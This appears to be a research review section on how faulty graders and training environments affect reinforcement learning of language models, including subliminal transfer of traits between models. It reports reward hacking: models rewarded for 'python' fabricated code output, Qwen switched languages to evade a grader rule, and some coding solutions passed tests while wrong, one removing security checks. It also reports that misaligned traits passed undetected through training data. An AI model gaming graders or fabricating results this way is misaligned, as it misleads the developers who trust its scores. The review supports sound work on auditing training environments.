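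Other papers usually cite this study for finding that up to 15% noise lowers scores by less than two points. In the revised figures, the losses are slightly smaller. Training with correct tests raised Qwen3 8B's average score from 48.7 to 89.0 out of 100. Noise of 5% to 20% lowered the final score by less than one point, 25% lowered it by 1.4 points and 30% by 2.0. Performance fell substantially at 40%. These estimates are uncertain. At 20% noise, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

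The arithmetic explains why the model could still learn. Reversing all the scores in a group turns each advantage *A* into −*A*. If this happens with probability *p*, the average advantage is (1 − *p*)*A* − *pA* = (1 − 2*p*)*A*. At 15% noise, 70% of the original advantage remains, and on average it still favours the right answers. (The training method also limits the size of each update, so the formula is only approximate.)

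Gupta and Joshi give a more general version. If a grader accepts a share *a* of wrong answers and rejects a share *b* of right ones, and its errors are otherwise random, the average gap between the scores of right and wrong answers shrinks from 1 to 1 − *a* − *b*. Training should move the model toward right answers as long as this gap is positive. But the formula does not give an error rate that is safe for every model. In one experiment they reviewed, reversing the scores on 40% of the questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's final accuracy only from 75.9% to 72.0%, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed.

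In Plesner and colleagues' experiments, the effect of noise also depended on its structure. At a rate of 10%, Qwen3 8B's best score was 89.1 when the results of whole groups were reversed and 86.4 when the results of individual answers were reversed, compared with 90.0 for correct tests. The 86.4 comes from only two runs. Reversing one answer's result changes its rank within the group, whereas reversing the whole group still separates the same answers but ranks them backwards.

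This does not make shared errors harmless in practice. Xin found that real graders' errors on answers to the same problem tend to occur together. Nor do these errors change at random from one round to the next. A grader that cannot parse fractions will reject them every time. Plesner and colleagues did not model such persistent blind spots, but they did try replacing the tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. The best score was 87.1 with a larger model as the grader and 70.4 with a smaller one. With the smaller grader, the score later fell to 65.2, even as the scores the grader gave rose.

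### Systematic grader errors

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted persistent errors in the grader used to train two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to solve sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Each of the 500 training steps used 64 new sums, with four answers to each. With a correct grader, the models went from about 20% right to 90%. The researchers then gave the grader one kind of error at a time and measured the models' real performance with the correct grader.

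| Planted error | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes at moderate rates | Slower, with a similar final score |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower, with a similar final score |
| Rejects every answer in English | Much slower, until the model finds a way around the rule |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Stalls at a lower score |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stalls at a lower score |
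| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapses to almost zero |

Wrong rejections mostly just slowed training, because the model could learn to avoid them. For example, when the grader rejected English, Qwen switched to Chinese and still learned the sums. Wrong acceptances did lasting damage. When the grader accepted answers that were only close, it was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50, so training put little pressure on the model to improve.

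The two words had different effects because the models learned a different habit with each. Models rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start and mostly still worked out the sum, while those rewarded for "python" wrote something that looked like code and made up its output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with the correct grader, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python".

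Egashira and colleagues measured this difference by averaging the advantages that a correct grader would have given to answers containing a given phrase. Rewarding a phrase that was common at the start led to collapse if its average was negative, and usually to a stall if its average was positive. Rare phrases with a negative average tended to disappear during training and did no harm.

The grader's initial error rate did not predict how well the models did. In one test, the grader accepted either only near misses that were too high or only those that were too low, so it made fewer errors at the start than a grader that accepted both. The models still did worse with it, perhaps because it consistently pushed them in one direction. An auditor who chose between these graders by initial error rate would have picked the worse one.

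Using the correct grader at one step in ten prevented most of the damage in the cases where training had stalled. Where training had collapsed, the correct grader was needed at every second step. A developer who can use a reliable grader for only part of the training should therefore still do so, but cannot count on it to prevent a collapse.

These experiments used small models, simple sums and planted errors, whereas real graders have several weaknesses at once. Gupta and Joshi's review suggests that the distinction between random and systematic errors still holds. In one study, training with an LLM judge collapsed in five of ten runs. But wrong acceptances don't always do harm. In another study, weak tests for Python problems raised scores during training by 8.4 points but barely affected accuracy on new problems.

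### Graders too weak to detect an unsolved task

Yao and colleagues audited TMax, a pool of 14,399 machine-made environments for command-line work. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 read each task's instruction, grader and setup files without running anything. The model judged whether someone who followed the instruction would pass, and whether passing would show that they had done the task.

GPT-5.4 found that 40.4% of the environments had a grader too weak to detect an unsolved task and only 35.8% had no defect. The share with weak graders was higher in two other pools, at 51.4% for TermiGen and 67.2% for TerminalTraj. These graders typically checked that an output file existed or had the right format, but not that its contents were correct. Other environments lacked a file that the task required or included one that contained the answer. One grader rejected the exact network address specified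 in the instruction because it accepted only a shorter form.

These percentages come from one model, so Yao and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 judge 120 of the environments without seeing the first verdicts. Claude found defects in 94 of the 105 environments that GPT-5.4 had called defective, but also in nine of the 15 it had passed. If the same rates held for the whole pool, Claude would pass about 21% of it (0.358 × 6/15 + 0.642 × 11/105). This estimate is rough because the sample gave rare and common defects equal weight. The two models also often disagreed about which defect an environment had, and chose the same one of eight verdicts only 22.5% of the time. The audit is therefore better at removing bad environments than at certifying good ones, and 40.4% is a loose estimate of the share of graders that are too weak.

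Removing environments seems to have helped. A training recipe that used fewer than 30% of the pool increased the gains from reinforcement learning by an average of 106% on one test and 30% on another. But Yao and colleagues also removed tasks that GPT-5.4 could not solve in two attempts and penalised the models for repeating themselves, so better graders may account for only part of the improvement.

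### Tasks that nobody could complete

An impossible task has the opposite defect, since even a perfect attempt fails. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model generate 500 websites, including shops, banks and clinics, with tasks such as placing an order. They called a task feasible if they could find at least one sequence of actions that completed it. Only 48.6% of the raw tasks were feasible.

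Each site had 12.4 defects on average. The most common were invalid or placeholder content and broken links, but missing buttons and missing steps were the most likely to make a task impossible. Zhang and colleagues combined fixed rules with language models that looked for different kinds of defect, then repaired what they found, starting with defects that affected many pages or caused others. After three rounds, 90.7% of tasks were feasible. The full method reached 94.8%. They also compared it with simpler checks and had people try the tasks:

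| How the researchers looked for defects | Feasible tasks | Tasks people completed |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 48.6% | 36.9% |
| Fixed rules only | 53.2% | 27.2% |
| One language model | 70.4% | 54.3% |
| Majority of five answers from a language model | 79.6% | 69.1% |
| Full method | 94.8% | 91.4% |

Fixed rules added fewer than five points because a shop can have working links on every page and still lack the button that confirms an order. Without the feasibility check, the share of feasible tasks fell to 75.6%, and the trained agent's success rate fell from 58.7% to 38.5%. A feasible task can still have a bad grader, so this check does not replace the one Yao and colleagues made.

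### Code that passed its tests

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined recorded solutions that developers had used to train a coding model. The developers had kept each solution because it passed its task's tests. Rajan ran each of 873 solutions alongside the reference fix for the same bug. In 19.4% of cases, the two behaved differently on an input that the bug report described.

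Two correct programs can give different results, for example by listing the same items in a different order. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the differences and judged 6.9% of the 873 solutions to be wrong. The rate was 6.4% counting only solutions that both Claude and another model judged wrong, and 10.5% counting those that at least one of them did. In a second training set, R2E-Gym, the rate was 5.4%. The faulty solutions included a login component that no longer made two of its security checks. No person labelled any of the cases, and the 12 code projects in the first set were not a random sample.

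A measured defect rate also depends on how well the auditor searches for defects. Rajan had models search for wrong solutions that would pass the tests for 49 of the 500 programming tasks in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. One model found them in 11 tasks, and a stronger one found them in 28 or 29, depending on the run. An auditor who repeats a check with a better model may therefore report more defects even if the tasks have not changed.

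OpenAI also found many tasks whose tests reject working solutions. Its *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, all of which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. They found serious flaws in 82 tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests rejected working solutions because they insisted on details of the implementation. The 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that were hard for its model. The 82 flawed tasks are 16% of the benchmark, which is a minimum because nobody audited the rest in this way.

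OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in another test, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken. Some are too strict, too vague or misleading because they come from real software projects, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The original programmers could ask a colleague what a bug report meant, but a model has only the text. Training tasks made from existing code start from the same kind of material.

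Making a grader stricter can cause it to reject correct solutions. When Rajan had a language model write stricter tests, 61.9% of them rejected the reference fix. An LLM judge was also unreliable at telling whether a new test worked, and 30 of the 61 approvals that Rajan could check by running the code were wrong. Rajan therefore ran every new test on both the reference fix and the wrong solution, and kept it only if the reference fix passed and the wrong solution failed. This produced usable tests for 290 of 324 wrong solutions in the first training set.

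### Flaws that no single item shows

A careful engineer could find most of these defects by studying one environment, but other flaws are patterns across the whole set. An early version of Sagtani and Garg's tasks leaked answers through extra information attached to the prompts. Someone reading one task could have mistaken this information for harmless labelling, and checking the answer key would not have revealed the leak. A program that only looked for keywords scored 100%, then 29.6% after the researchers fixed the leak. Auditing a whole family this way, by running a program too simple to solve the tasks, takes little effort.

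Some patterns mean nothing to a human reader. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a language model, the "teacher", to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only numbers in a fixed format and trained a "student", a copy of the original model, on the lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and about 60% of the time afterwards, although no list mentioned an animal.

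The same thing happened with a more worrying trait in another teacher, which had learned to write insecure code and had become hostile in unrelated conversations. Cloud and colleagues also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its lists. Students trained on the remaining numbers still gave harmful answers to ordinary questions almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of normal teachers. LLM judges could not reliably detect the traits in the data.

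The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models, so the numbers probably did not contain a hidden message that any reader could learn to decode. Cloud and colleagues also gave a mathematical reason. If two models start with the same parameters and one changes slightly, training the other for one small step on the changed model's outputs moves it in the same general direction, whatever the outputs are about.

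In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect with freely available models and traced it to a small number of places in the text where teachers with different preferences would have chosen different words or digits. Leaving these places out of training mostly removed the effect. Even rephrasing the prompts usually suppressed it.

Both studies trained student models to imitate a teacher's output, as developers do when they train on worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, a model learns mainly from scores on its own answers, so the experiments do not show that a trait can pass through the wording of a task or through a grader. The risk is clearest for the demonstrations that models are often trained on before reinforcement learning.

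An auditor here would have needed to examine the source of the number lists, because each list was acceptable by any rule about its content and reading more of them would not have helped. An auditor with access to the teacher can ask about its favourite animal or test whether it writes insecure code. If there is a record of how the teacher was made, the auditor can also check whether the teacher and student share a base model and, if so, have a different model generate the data. A test that takes more compute is to train one copy of the student on the teacher's data and another on data from an unmodified teacher, then compare their behaviour.

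These tests work only for traits that someone thinks to look for. They also depend on a good lineage record, because a product name is not enough to identify the base model. Cloud and colleagues found that traits could pass between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which OpenAI sold as separate models but had developed from the same starting point.
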